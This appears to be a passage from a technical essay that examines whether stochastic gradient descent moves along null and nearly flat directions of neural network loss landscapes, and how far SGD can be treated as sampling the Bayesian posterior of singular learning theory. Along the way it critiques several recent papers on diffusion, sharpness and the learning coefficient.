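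Gross and colleagues derive the relation a third way, from the coupling between layers. They find no such relation in a one-layer linear network trained on random inputs with noisy labels, but they do find it in a network with two layers. Their derivation requires more examples than parameters. With more parameters than examples, the linear model fits every label, and both the noise and the fluctuations vanish at the solution.

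All three explanations are compatible with no motion along null directions, but none requires it. Variance can decrease as curvature decreases without reaching zero.

### Spreading in nearly flat directions

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, published in May 2026 by Igor Ignashin and others, seems to contradict this picture. It reports that the variance in nearly flat directions keeps growing for as long as the runs last. For a direction of curvature h, its formula for the variance after n steps (n counts steps here, not training examples) is

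variance ≈ γη²n(h + ε), as long as ηnh is much less than one.

The constant γ relates the strength of the minibatch noise to the curvature, and ε is a small residual noise. In sharp directions, the variance levels off at about ηγ/2. The formula is compatible with Feng and Tu's finding, because the variance in a flat direction can still be growing while it is smaller than in any other direction.

The evidence for spreading comes from two networks small enough that their Hessians can be computed exactly. One is a 386-parameter fully connected network that classifies digits, and the other is a 960-parameter transformer trained to replace each character of a Shakespeare text with the next letter of the alphabet. Their largest curvatures were about 6 and 217, respectively, but most were close to zero and some were slightly negative. For the digit network, 1,000 runs started from the same reference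 point, and their spread was measured along each eigenvector of the Hessian. In both networks, the variance levelled off in sharp directions and kept growing in nearly flat ones. The predicted and measured variances followed similar patterns across directions, although the theory does not predict their overall size.

A third experiment used a transformer with 6.6 million parameters, 50 runs and three learning rates, but it measured only the 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at nearly the same value in all 20, as the formula predicts. Their curvatures all lay between 46.5 and 55.8, so this is a weak test of whether the variance is independent of curvature. The experiment is a better test of the effect of finite steps. At η = 0.01, the continuous-time equation gave variances about 23% too low, while the median error of the discrete formula was below 10%. The network was also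 far from a minimum. Its validation loss was 6.63, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 760.

### Where the predicted spreading comes from

At h = 0, the formula reduces to γη²nε, so it predicts no spreading without ε. The paper describes ε as "necessary only for the regularization of negative eigenvalues". A variance cannot be negative, so the noise variance cannot be proportional to a negative curvature. The formula therefore assumes the noise in a flat direction and does not explain it.

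The paper's other arguments don't supply a reason either. The paper proposes a simple mechanism for the link between noise and curvature, in which each example's loss depends on the parameters through a single weighted sum. This makes the noise exactly proportional to the Hessian, with no ε. The paper also shows that the usual continuous-time equation omits a term of order η², but that term is proportional to the square of the average gradient, which is zero along a flat direction.

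The measured growth does not depend on these arguments, but it also has a less surprising explanation. A direction of curvature h needs a time of about 1/(2h) to settle. At the learning rate of 0.001 used for the Shakespeare network, 1,111 steps (the length the paper mentions for the digit runs) cover a time of 1.1. Every direction with a curvature well below 0.45 would still be spreading, even if C equaled H and ε were zero. To show that some noise remains at zero curvature, the experiment would have to measure the growth rate in directions of smaller and smaller curvature, until the curvature is too small to account for it.

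### Null directions or only flat ones

Any residual noise contradicts the claim about null directions only if those directions are null for the Fisher matrix. The negative curvatures suggest that many are not. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is never negative, so negative curvature must come from the residual term. That term can also cancel a positive Gauss–Newton term, as in the cosine and sine model, which leaves near-zero curvature in a direction that is not null for the Fisher matrix.

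Huang and Deng attribute the cluster of zero Hessian eigenvalues in large networks to the networks' symmetries. Symmetries can explain only some of the near-zero eigenvalues in the digit network. If it has one hidden layer of ReLUs and ten outputs, its 386 parameters allow at most 35 hidden units. Rescaling these units gives at most 35 null directions, and parameter changes that shift all ten class scores equally give at most 36 more. Inactive units could add others, but most of the 386 eigenvalues lie near zero, so many of the flat directions probably affect the predictions.

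Jitter across the valley can also spread the weights somewhat along true null directions, as a second-order effect. The paper's full equation for the variance includes this effect as a random curvature that links two directions, but the simplified version drops it because the linking terms were small in the paper's experiments. Along a null direction the direct noise is zero, so this effect would be the largest remaining source of variance.

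After a fixed number of steps, direct noise gives a variance proportional to η²/B, and noise caused by jitter gives a variance proportional to η³/B². Dividing the learning rate by ten would therefore divide the variance from direct noise by 100 and the variance from jitter by 1,000. The paper compares learning rates only for the sharp directions of its larger transformer.

The experiment's main runs drew the examples in each minibatch with replacement, while ordinary training reshuffles the data and uses every example once per pass. When the digit network was trained with reshuffling instead, the variance between runs fell sharply.

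In the model with losses +aw and −aw, w performs a random walk when each minibatch is one example drawn with replacement. With reshuffling, the two steps in each pass cancel, so w returns to its starting point after every pass. A network trained with the usual reshuffling may therefore barely move along a direction that is flat but not null, so a lack of movement is not enough to identify a null direction.

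### Motion after the loss has settled

The weights of large networks keep moving after training appears to have finished. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) continued training five standard pretrained image-classification networks for ten more passes through the data. Each network moved a nearly constant distance per step, and its squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps. They call this anomalous diffusion because the exponent differs from one, its value in ordinary diffusion.

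Their theory approximates the loss by a quadratic bowl and assumes that the noise is proportional to H, so it has no noise along directions of zero curvature. It predicts the mean squared length of a step as

η² tr(C)/(B(1 − β²)),

where β is the momentum coefficient and C is σ²H for some constant σ². They estimated σ² tr(H) from one run, and the formula then matched the speeds measured at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum coefficients. This confirms how the total noise scales, but the total is the same however the noise divides among the directions.

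Kunin and colleagues projected the training path of an 18-layer network onto the 1st and 30th steepest directions, whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six, and found that the path spread about equally along both. Isotropic noise would have made the variance about six times as large along the flatter direction, so the result supports noise proportional to curvature. However, it covers only two of the network's millions of directions, both steep, so it does not directly test the null directions.

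Distance can keep growing for a long time even if no null direction moves. In a quadratic bowl with C = H, every direction that has settled contributes the same amount to the mean squared distance, and steep directions settle first. If lowering the curvature threshold a hundredfold brings ten times as many directions above it, then a run a hundred times as long lets ten times as many directions settle, and the mean squared distance grows as the square root of time. Other distributions of curvature give other exponents below one. A power law can therefore come from many confined directions settling one after another, without unbounded spreading along a valley.

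Exponents above one need a different explanation. Kunin and colleagues found that the learning rate, batch size and momentum could each change the type of anomalous diffusion, and that a larger learning rate lowered the exponent. They attribute high exponents to correlations between velocities at different steps. But in a steady state, momentum of 0.9 keeps the velocity positively correlated for only tens of steps, so an exponent above one over thousands of steps would point to drift. Steady drift gives an exponent of two. Weight decay, which their equations include, could cause drift along null directions even without noise there.

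Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, tracked networks from the start of training, using SGD without momentum. For a 14-layer network trained on small photographs, they measured the squared distance between the weights at different times within windows of 1,000 steps. This squared distance grew as a power of the time between them, with an exponent above one early in training and 0.78 from about step 21,000 of 24,000. In a run ten times as long, the weights were still spreading slowly at the end.

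Chen and colleagues attribute the fast early motion to occasional large jumps on a fractal-like loss surface. Ordinary descent is a simpler explanation for much of it. At a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was two for the first 5,000 steps, as it is for motion in a straight line. Their control simulation on a smooth bowl also gave an exponent close to two. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 changed the early exponent by at most about 15%, which is also easier to explain if most of the motion is descent.

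The exponent of 0.78 late in training is consistent with confined diffusion. It would arise if the number of directions with curvature above a threshold grew about sixfold when the threshold was lowered tenfold. Some drift seems to remain, because the local exponent was again above one at lags of more than 532 steps. These measurements are time averages within one run, which mix drift with diffusion. Both research groups also sum the squared displacements of all the weights, so neither total can show whether any of the motion is along null directions.

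### Circulation without spreading

SGD can also keep moving in loops. In equilibrium, every movement is as common as its reverse, which is called detailed balance. Gross and colleagues explain that a mismatch between C and H breaks this condition and produces persistent currents. For SGD without momentum in a quadratic bowl, the currents vanish if C and H have the same principal directions, even if their eigenvalues differ.

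The earlier bowl has curvatures 1 and 2 and noise only along the diagonal (1, 1). Solving for the average velocity at each point shows that probability circulates along ellipses, completing a loop in about 4.4 units of time, while the spread of the parameters stays the same.

In trained networks, this kind of current is probably weak among the steep directions. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise covariance C along the 100 steepest directions of the Hessian H in a convolutional network. The noise in different directions had an average correlation of 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated C at random. C and H therefore share approximately the same principal directions.

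Momentum produces a second kind of current, which connects position and velocity along a single direction, as in a swinging pendulum. It does not require a mismatch between C and H. Kunin and colleagues plotted position against velocity for the 1st and 30th steepest directions of their 18-layer network and found noisy clockwise rotations at different rates.

The pendulum-like circulation needs a restoring force, so it stops in a direction with zero curvature and no weight decay, where that force is zero. Both kinds of circulation stay within the bounded region that the steady state occupies, so neither can carry SGD ever further along a valley.

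### The measurement that would decide

A decisive experiment would start many runs from one checkpoint and measure their motion along directions that leave the predictions unchanged. The simplest choice would be SGD without momentum or weight decay, sampling examples with replacement. The 386-parameter network is an easy place to start because its full Fisher matrix has only about 149,000 entries. In a larger ReLU network, rescaling the weights of each active hidden unit gives one null direction per unit, without any eigenvalue calculation.

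The experiment would first project each example's gradient at the checkpoint onto the null directions of the Fisher matrix. These components should be zero apart from rounding error. It would then repeat the projection for directions that have equally small curvature but change the predictions. Nonzero components there would show that the loss is flat because the effects of different examples cancel.

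The next step is to let the runs proceed and measure their average movement separately from the spread between them. Because the valley bends, projecting the movement onto a fixed direction would pick up some motion across the valley. For rescaling directions, measuring the difference between the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights avoids this problem, just as measuring Q does in the two-weight network. The variance estimate is accurate to within about 20% with 50 runs and about 4% with 1,000. The table shows how much each source of motion would contribute over n steps, before any restoring force or change in the noise becomes important.

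| Source of motion | Average movement | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minibatch noise | none | proportional to η²n/B |
| Noise caused by jitter across the valley | none to leading order | proportional to η³n/B² |
| Drift caused by that jitter | proportional to η²n/B | much smaller than for direct noise |
| Added isotropic noise, as a control | little over short distances | 2Tηn |

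Repeating the runs at several learning rates and batch sizes would distinguish these sources. Along the null directions, the average should move in proportion to η²n/B, while the variance should grow only as η³n/B². Along flat directions that change the predictions, the variance should be proportional to η²n/B. If the variance also scales as η²n/B in the directions where *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* found spreading, its results and the absence of noise along null directions are both correct.

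## How much of the Bayesian account survives

If such an experiment found no direct noise along null directions, the Bayesian account of SGD would lose its simplest mechanism. A posterior weights a valley by its volume, but an SGD run depends only on the gradients and noise at its current position, so the valley's length does not affect it.

The objection is harder to answer for singular points. SGD might favour broad basins for several reasons, but none of them obviously draws it to the points where valleys cross. Larsson's descent through ever more singular strata relies on isotropic noise. The choice of point also may not affect predictions. In the two-weight network with c = 0, every point on both valleys gives the same function. The choice does matter if training stops above the valley floor, or if weight settings that fit the training data equally well give different predictions on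 new inputs.

Theorems about posteriors also describe a different process from training. As the number of examples n grows, the balance between nL and λ log n changes, and the posterior can jump from one region to another. A training run usually has a fixed dataset and a growing number of steps. Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that there is no rigorous justification yet for carrying conclusions from one process over to the other. He expects the relation between SGD and the posterior to remain unsolved for some time.

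### Where the Gibbs assumption enters

Many arguments connect SGD to Bayesian inference by treating SGD as a sampler from the Gibbs distribution exp(−L/T). *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) states that this requires the gradient covariance to be constant and proportional to the identity matrix. SGD would then be Langevin dynamics, which in equilibrium visits each minimum in proportion to its Bayesian evidence (the marginal likelihood of the region around it).

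Even isotropic noise would usually give the wrong temperature. If the noise has variance one in every direction, η = 0.01 and B = 10 give T = 0.0005, which is the temperature of a posterior for 2,000 examples, whatever the size of the training set. This is why the literature often describes SGD as sampling a tempered posterior.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use this connection in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later starts to generalise. They justify the Bayesian view by citing Mandt and colleagues and noting that Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior often approximates noisy SGD with a constant step size. But Mandt and colleagues' derivation assumes that the noise covariance has full rank and the loss is a quadratic bowl, and neither holds along the null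 directions of a singular network. A Langevin approximation would also require isotropic noise.

Their calculation of λ does not depend on this approximation. They study networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With K neurons, d = 2p inputs and p outputs, a generic solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

provided that the network is not too wide. Each neuron has d + p weights, and its rescaling freedom removes one of them from the count. For p = 97 and K = 100, λ is 14,500, compared with 14,550 for a regular model with the same number of parameters. The rescaling valleys therefore lower λ by only 50, and any large difference between memorising and generalising solutions has to come from elsewhere.

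Cullen and colleagues also separate which basin has the higher posterior probability from when SGD moves between basins. They answer the first question with formulas and the second with experiments that track estimates of λ during training. The formulas still hold if SGD has no noise along null directions, but there is then one less reason to expect SGD to move toward the basins with higher posterior probability.

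### Diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to derive the connection for degenerate minima. They compare late training to diffusion through a porous material such as soil, in which obstacles slow a particle down. If p(w, t) is the probability density of the parameters, their equation is

𝒟ᵅp = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L).

The left side is a Caputo fractional derivative of order α, between zero and one. It replaces the current rate of change with a weighted sum of past rates, so the process has a memory and spreads more slowly than Brownian motion. D is the diffusion coefficient, and γ sets the strength of the drift. (The paper prints a minus sign before the drift term, but its solution requires a plus.)

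The learning coefficient λ plays the part of the medium's fractal dimension. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast the process reaches new territory: the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). The distance from the start then grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)), and at a length scale ξ the diffusion coefficient is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Where D is roughly constant, the steady state is proportional to exp(−γL/D). For γ = 1, raising this density to the power nD gives exp(−nL), the likelihood of the data, and multiplying by a prior gives the posterior. In this sense, SGD samples a tempered posterior, and D describes how accessible a region is.

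The argument works only if D is a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from a diffusion matrix proportional to the Hessian, which correctly gives no diffusion along flat directions. They then replace it with a multiple of the identity, because the difference between the two matrices becomes small when the learning rate is small or the batch is large. But both matrices shrink to zero in that limit, so their difference would shrink whatever their shapes. If 1% of directions have equal noise and the rest have none, the best multiple of the identity has an error 99.5% of the size of the original matrix, compared with 100% for a matrix of zeros.

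The replacement matters most along null directions, because it adds the diffusion that SGD lacks there. A separate theorem in the paper assumes isotropic diffusion along the degenerate directions, with diffusion coefficient D. For a loss tolerance ε and a fixed escape route, the time to cross a degenerate region is then proportional to ε^λ/D, so it grows without limit as D goes to zero.

The experiments do not fill this gap. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit a power law to the distance travelled by small language models, vision networks and many networks trained on handwritten digits, then calculate d_s from its exponent and an estimate of λ. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ is then equivalent to an exponent of at most ½. The exponents were between 0.32 and 0.49 for three language models and about 0.004 for an 18-layer vision network. At 0.004, the distance grows by about 3% over 2,000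 steps, so the excellent fit describes a nearly constant distance. As explained in the previous section, confined directions that settle one after another can also produce exponents below ½.

The formula for D is also unreliable at short length scales. At ξ = 0.5, it gives about 2 for the smallest language model but about 2²⁵¹ for the vision network, which hardly moved. A larger λ lowers D at scales above one but raises it at scales below one.

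The direct comparison with the posterior used ξ = 0.5, a value chosen by checking how well the theory matched the SGD results at different scales. For this comparison, 500 small ReLU networks were trained from different random starting points on 512 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The solutions were grouped into clusters, which were compared with samples from SGLD. Untempered SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over clusters was only 0.009.

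This close agreement is weak evidence of a steady state. With B = 128, 200 passes through 512 points take 800 steps. At η = 0.01, that is a training time of 8 (steps times learning rate), so directions with curvature below about 0.06 did not have time to settle. The SGLD runs started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimates of λ. Each run took about 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, enough to spread each parameter by about 0.3 along a flat direction if the noise variance equals the step size. Both distributions may therefore still reflect their starting points.

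In the conference abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker add "if it exists" to their claim about the local steady state. They are right to emphasize accessibility, because a region that SGD cannot reach should have less weight than the posterior gives it. But a scalar D does not express that restriction along an exact null direction.

### Volume that acts through the starting point

The volume of good parameters can influence training even if SGD never samples a valley. Random initialization already samples parameter space, so functions that many parameter settings produce are more likely to appear at initialization. Training may preserve some of this bias toward them.

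In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with Bayesian sampling at the level of functions. They trained standard networks many times until each made no errors on its training set, and estimated the probability that training ends at a given function. They then compared this with the function's posterior probability, conditional on zero training error. In both cases, a tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability, and even among these functions the two probabilities were strongly correlated. They conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner to first order and is not the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions, but allow for second-order differences between optimisers.

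Their result is compatible with SGD having no noise along null directions. A function's posterior probability sums over all the weights that produce it, so moving along a valley where the function stays the same does not affect the comparison. But a correlation between the two probabilities is not enough to identify its cause.

In a linear model, the starting point can account for all the variation among trained solutions. Suppose a model outputs w·x, has 10,000 weights, and can fit 100 training examples exactly. Each weight starts as an independent normal random number. Every gradient is a linear combination of the 100 inputs, so training leaves the component of w in the 9,900 directions orthogonal to them at its random initial value. Once the model fits the examples exactly, the labels determine w in the remaining 100 directions.

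If we use the same normal distribution as a prior and condition on an exact fit, the labels again determine 100 directions and leave the prior unchanged in the other 9,900. If SGD converges, its final weights therefore follow the posterior distribution exactly, and its predictions on new inputs follow the posterior predictive distribution. This match holds only if no noise acts along the null directions. Isotropic noise without a penalty on large weights would eventually spread the weights more widely than the prior does.

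The exact match depends on the valley being straight. The two-weight network with c = 1 has a curved valley, and gradient flow keeps Q = u² − w² at its initial value. If u and w are initially drawn from independent standard normal distributions, 59% of runs end with Q between −1 and 1. The posterior with the same prior and plentiful data puts 40% of its probability in that range. With label noise, SGD eventually brings almost all runs into the range, so longer training can remove the partial match that initialization provides.

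The volume of starting points that lead to a minimum also differs from the volume in the free energy. Suppose two minima of equal loss attract starting points from equally wide regions but have curvatures of 1 and 100. Evenly spread starting points lead to each minimum half of the time, but the posterior favours the flatter one by 10 to 1. Mingard and colleagues' results support the idea that random networks already favour the right functions, but do not show that SGD favours minima with a low λ.

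### A low trace and a low learning coefficient

SGD's drift favours some minima over others, often the same ones that the posterior favours. When C = H, the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. If a curved direction becomes flat and nothing else changes, both the trace and λ fall. In the small experiment with loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², SGD drifts slowly along the line towards its most singular point, which the posterior also favours.

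The preferences conflict if flattening one direction makes another steeper. For example, suppose region A has two transverse curvatures of 1, while region B has one curvature of 10 and an exactly flat second direction of length one. Both have the same minimal loss and a flat prior.

| | Region A: curvatures 1 and 1 | Region B: curvature 10 and a flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 10 |
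| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | ½ |
| Excess loss under SGD, η/B = 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Relative posterior probability, n = 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Relative posterior probability, n = 50,000 | 1 | 28 |

The posterior favours region B once n exceeds about 63, and B's advantage grows as √n. But SGD drifts towards region A along any connecting valley where the trace changes steadily.

We can also write both preferences as penalties on the loss. To leading order, the posterior ranks regions by L + λ(log n)/n, while SGD with C = H moves along a valley as if its loss were L + (η/4B) tr H. At n = 50,000, the posterior would still favour B if B's loss were up to about 0.00007 higher than A's. At η/B = 0.001, SGD would still favour A if A's loss were up to 0.002 higher than B's. The posterior's penalty shrinks with more data, and SGD's shrinks with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch.

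The sparse regression discussed earlier separates the trace from λ even more clearly. Each coefficient is uⱼ² − vⱼ², and label noise leads SGD to a solution in which most coefficients are zero. With 100 examples and 10,000 coefficients, the training loss has 100 curved directions at a typical exact fit, but only five at a sparse solution with five nonzero coefficients. This is because changing a pair of weights that are both zero does not affect the output to first order.

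Nevertheless, the training loss has λ = 50 at both solutions. Fitting 100 examples to within ε restricts each of 100 combinations of the coefficients to a range of about √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε⁵⁰. A flat prior on uⱼ and vⱼ makes small coefficients more likely, but their density grows only logarithmically near zero, too slowly to change the exponent. SGD therefore finds a solution that generalises better without lowering λ.

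The model with outputs zx and zy is another example, since SGD contracts towards the origin even though λ and the multiplicity are the same across the plane. So a preference for flatness can be useful even if it differs from the preference that the free energy describes.

### A stationary distribution that needs an invertible Fisher matrix

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, from June 2026, aims to avoid a known weakness of the trace, which changes when the parameters change units. It replaces the trace with tr(F⁻¹H), the curvature relative to the Fisher matrix, and calls this Riemannian sharpness. Assuming noise proportional to F, it derives a density near each minimum of

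exp(−(B/η)L)

and concludes that SGD favours minima with low Riemannian sharpness.

The theory does not apply where F is degenerate, because F⁻¹ does not exist there and the paper assumes that F is positive definite near every minimum. Its generalisation bound has the smallest eigenvalue of F in a denominator, so the bound becomes infinite when F has a null direction. The SGD equation is still well defined, but, as shown earlier, it has no unique stationary distribution in a straight valley.

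The density is usually wrong even when F is invertible. The paper's derivation requires drift and diffusion to cancel at every point. Substituting the density into that condition gives F∇L = 2∇L, which holds in a quadratic bowl with F = H only if every curvature is 2. The correct density, as shown earlier, has the same variance in every direction.

If F equals H, the Riemannian sharpness is the number of parameters, so it cannot be used to rank regular minima. The paper also assumes zero training loss at every minimum. With cross-entropy, this means the model assigns probability one to every training label, so both the noise and the Fisher matrix are zero.

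In its experiments, the paper adds a small damping constant δ to the diagonal of F before inverting it. If F = H, this changes the sharpness to

Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + δ),

which counts the directions whose curvature is well above δ. It equals twice the expected λ̂ for a quadratic loss when δ = γ/(nβ). Damping therefore turns a quantity that is undefined in singular models into a measure of effective dimension, at a scale that the experimenter chooses.

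On handwritten digits with η = 0.01, the Riemannian sharpness was 388 at B = 32 and 71,656 at B = 512, while the ordinary trace was 0.8 and 143.7. The sharpness is about 500 times the trace in both cases, as one would expect if a damping constant near 0.002 outweighed most of the Fisher entries, making the sharpness roughly the trace divided by that constant. These experiments therefore support a link between smaller batches and a lower trace, but they provide little evidence about curvature relative to F.

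### The learning coefficient without a sampler

The local learning coefficient λ can be defended without assuming that SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior. Murfet told Filan that it is meaningful in its own right because it describes how the loss changes when a trained network's weights are perturbed. The estimator adds its own isotropic noise, so the estimate does not depend on how the optimiser reached those weights.

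Murfet also described evidence that λ̂ is useful in practice. For language models with about three million parameters, changes in λ̂ helped divide training into four or five stages that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. He trusts these changes more than the absolute values, which he thinks are probably wrong in these models. SGD followed the posterior's preference in a small model built to study how networks store more features than they have neurons, but he considers it very unclear whether this holds in general. He expects comparisons of λ to be more informative for similar solutions than for distant ones, because which of two distant solutions training reaches depends on the whole training path.

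This defence is convincing for λ as a description of a trained network, but it does not explain why training produced that network or why λ should predict test error. Murfet acknowledged the second gap, noting that Watanabe's theorems concern errors averaged over the posterior and that nobody has systematically connected these to the test error of networks trained by SGD.

In simple valleys, we can close this gap without sampling along the valley. With label noise and n examples, the best fit of the two-weight network estimates the product uw with variance σ²/(nm). The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is then 1/(2n), or λ/n, the same as for the Bayesian average. This is true at every point of the valley because all the points give the same predictions. The agreement may not hold where the posterior averages over different functions.

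A constant learning rate adds an error larger than the predicted λ/n. For n = 50,000, λ/n is 0.00001. With η = 0.01, B = 10 and m = σ² = 1, jitter across the valley at (1, 1) adds about 0.0005, or fifty times as much. To bring the error down to λ/n, SGD has to lower its learning rate late in training or average its parameters over time.

### Directions below the noise floor

Exact valleys may also be the wrong idealisation for large networks, whose training often ends well above any minimum. With a constant learning rate, the loss levels off at a noise floor, and differences in loss much smaller than this floor have little effect on SGD. Nearly flat regions might then act like exact valleys, with the noise scale η/B taking the place of 1/n in the Bayesian theory.

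This works well for Langevin dynamics. Suppose the curvatures are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. With a localisation strength that allows a spread of about one in flat directions, λ̂ is about 1.9 at T = 0.0005. It rises by ½ for every tenfold drop in temperature, as one more direction becomes steep enough to matter. The effective number of parameters depends on the temperature even though no direction is exactly null.

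SGD with C = H also has a noise floor, but its height does not reflect the number of directions in this way. In the same example with η/B = 0.001, the excess loss is (η/4B) × 1.11, or about 0.0003, and the steepest direction contributes 90% of it. SGD also fails to spread through the directions below the floor, as the earlier comparison with Langevin dynamics showed, because they receive too little noise.

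The comparison with exact valleys works better in directions that are flat only because the effects of different examples cancel. Noise remains in these directions, so SGD can spread along them, although they are not null directions.

In the other case, SGD can drift along a nearly flat valley even though the loss rises slightly. If the trace of the Hessian falls by one per unit of distance and η/B = 0.001, SGD can climb slopes of up to 0.00025. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers this limit to 0.000025. On slopes steeper than the limit, SGD moves back towards lower loss.
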